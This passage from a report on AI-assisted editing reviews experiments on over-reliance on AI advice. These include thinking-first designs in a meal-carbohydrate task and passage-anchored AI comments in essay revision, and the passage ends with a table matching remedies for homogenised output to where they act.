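Variety also depends on whether an organisation shows all its editors headlines from the same four personas or gives each editor a set from a different persona. Sharing the four personas gives each editor a wider choice, but they can all still pick the same one. Their headlines are more likely to differ if each works from a different persona, though each may then have less choice. An experiment that compared the two arrangements, and recorded both the candidates and the choices, would show how much variety people preserve.

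### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A person who decides what she thinks before she sees the AI's answer has something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether this helps people catch the AI's mistakes. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to remove and another to replace it, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice with reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

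Some people had no AI, and others saw its advice straight away. Three other designs were meant to make people think for themselves before they read the advice. People either had to give their own answer first and could then change it, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows one average for these three designs because the differences between them were not significant.

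| Correct answers | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that encourage thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the three thinking-first designs were more than three times as likely to remove the right ingredient as those who saw the advice immediately, but they were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. People who write down an answer before seeing the advice may still abandon it. If those who answered first were initially as accurate as the group without AI, and ended near the average for the three designs, they abandoned nearly half of their correct answers.

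Overall accuracy did not improve, apparently because people also made less use of good advice. The table implies that when the AI was right, about 72% of people who saw its advice immediately removed the right ingredient, compared with 67% in the other designs. This gap is small and uncertain, but if people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only once in twenty questions, the thinking-first designs would reduce overall accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. These designs make most sense where the AI is often wrong, or where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

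People also found these designs more complex than immediate advice, though not more mentally demanding. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with the systems they liked and trusted more. A publisher that chooses software based on its editors' preferences could therefore pick the version with which editors miss the most errors.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, these people got both choices right 11% of the time, up from 2%, while the others' increase from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the evidence that thinking first helps only some people is weak.

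People did make a selection in this task, but it had a best answer, so the experiment can't show whether editors who commit themselves first would publish more varied headlines. The evidence on that question comes from the writing experiments, in which people who supplied the plan or idea before the AI wrote preserved much of the variety in their stories.

Writing a full headline first would cancel much of the time saved by choosing from AI-generated ones. The library editor could instead write one line about the news, such as "the council has postponed the closure until spring", before the candidates appear. She could then reject "Council saves Elm Street library" because it contradicts her line. If her line mentioned the budget, she could also notice that none of the candidates does. This takes less work than writing a headline, but researchers would need to test whether editors use the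 line to judge the candidates or just type something to make them appear.

People's first answers are also useful even if they change them later. In the panel example, an organisation could average the ten reviewers' unaided scores and add the AI's score once, so that an error by the AI would not affect all ten reviewers' scores.

### Comments attached to passages

An interface can also affect how much of a person's own text remains after revision. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a system that attaches AI comments to particular passages, as a colleague might in a shared document. Both used GPT-4o inside Microsoft Word. Twenty-two university students each revised four sample essays from a US college admissions test, two with each interface. One essay in each pair needed local edits, such as changes to grammar and word choice, and the other needed changes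 to its structure or argument.

When students used attached comments for local edits, they changed 6.8% of the text, compared with 22.5% when they used the chatbot. Each paste averaged 35 words with comments and 199 with the chatbot. One student said of the chatbot's version, "I would read it over, like, yeah that looks good to me." For structural edits, students still pasted less at a time with comments, but the share of the essay that changed did not differ significantly.

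The students felt more responsible for the result when they used attached comments than when they used the chatbot. They rated their agreement that they were the main contributor at 4.0 out of 5 with the comments, compared with 2.3 with the chatbot. They also found the work more mentally demanding, rating it 81 out of 100 compared with 52. Lou and colleagues regard this effort as useful because it comes from deciding on each change separately. They conclude that the quality of the revisions was comparable, but the only measure of quality they report is how well the students thought they had done.

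The interfaces differed in the length of their advice as well as where it appeared. The comments averaged 29 words and the chatbot's replies about 300, so the chatbot gave students much more text to paste. A chatbot that offered only short suggestions might have produced similar results, even without attaching its suggestions to passages.

Changing less text is an advantage only if the extra changes were unnecessary. Some students may have changed too little in essays full of grammatical errors. The experiment did not measure how alike the revised essays were. Attached comments plausibly protect variety, because Padmakumar and He found that the similarity in AI-assisted essays came mostly from text the model had contributed. But if the AI gives everyone the same advice, their essays could still become more alike in content, even if each writer uses their own wording.

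### Matching remedies to problems

A remedy that works at one stage can fail to prevent narrowing at another. For instance, varied candidates don't help an editor who accepts the first one, and a bonus for originality does little for an editor whose four candidates are all about the rescue. The table shows where each remedy acts and how closely the tests resemble choosing from a set of options.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Outcomes tested | Did people select from a set? |
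|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for originality | How much AI text people keep | Similarity and technical quality of stories and pitches | No, they wrote and edited with a chatbot |
| Asking for answers with probabilities | The candidate set | Diversity and quality of model output | No, a program picked replies in one task |
| Personas or several models | The candidate set, and differences between users' sets | Diversity of AI answers and of people's stories and hypotheses | No, people wrote or edited, or researchers took AI answers directly |
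| Adjusting the model's weights | The candidate set | Repetition within and between models | No |
| Human idea or plan first | What the work is about | Diversity and quality of stories | No, though some students approved or rejected AI text |
| Own answer first, a delay, or advice on request | The moment when people see the advice | Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong | Yes, from lists with a best answer |
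| Comments attached to passages | Revision of an existing text | Amount of text changed, sense of control and effort | No, they revised essays |
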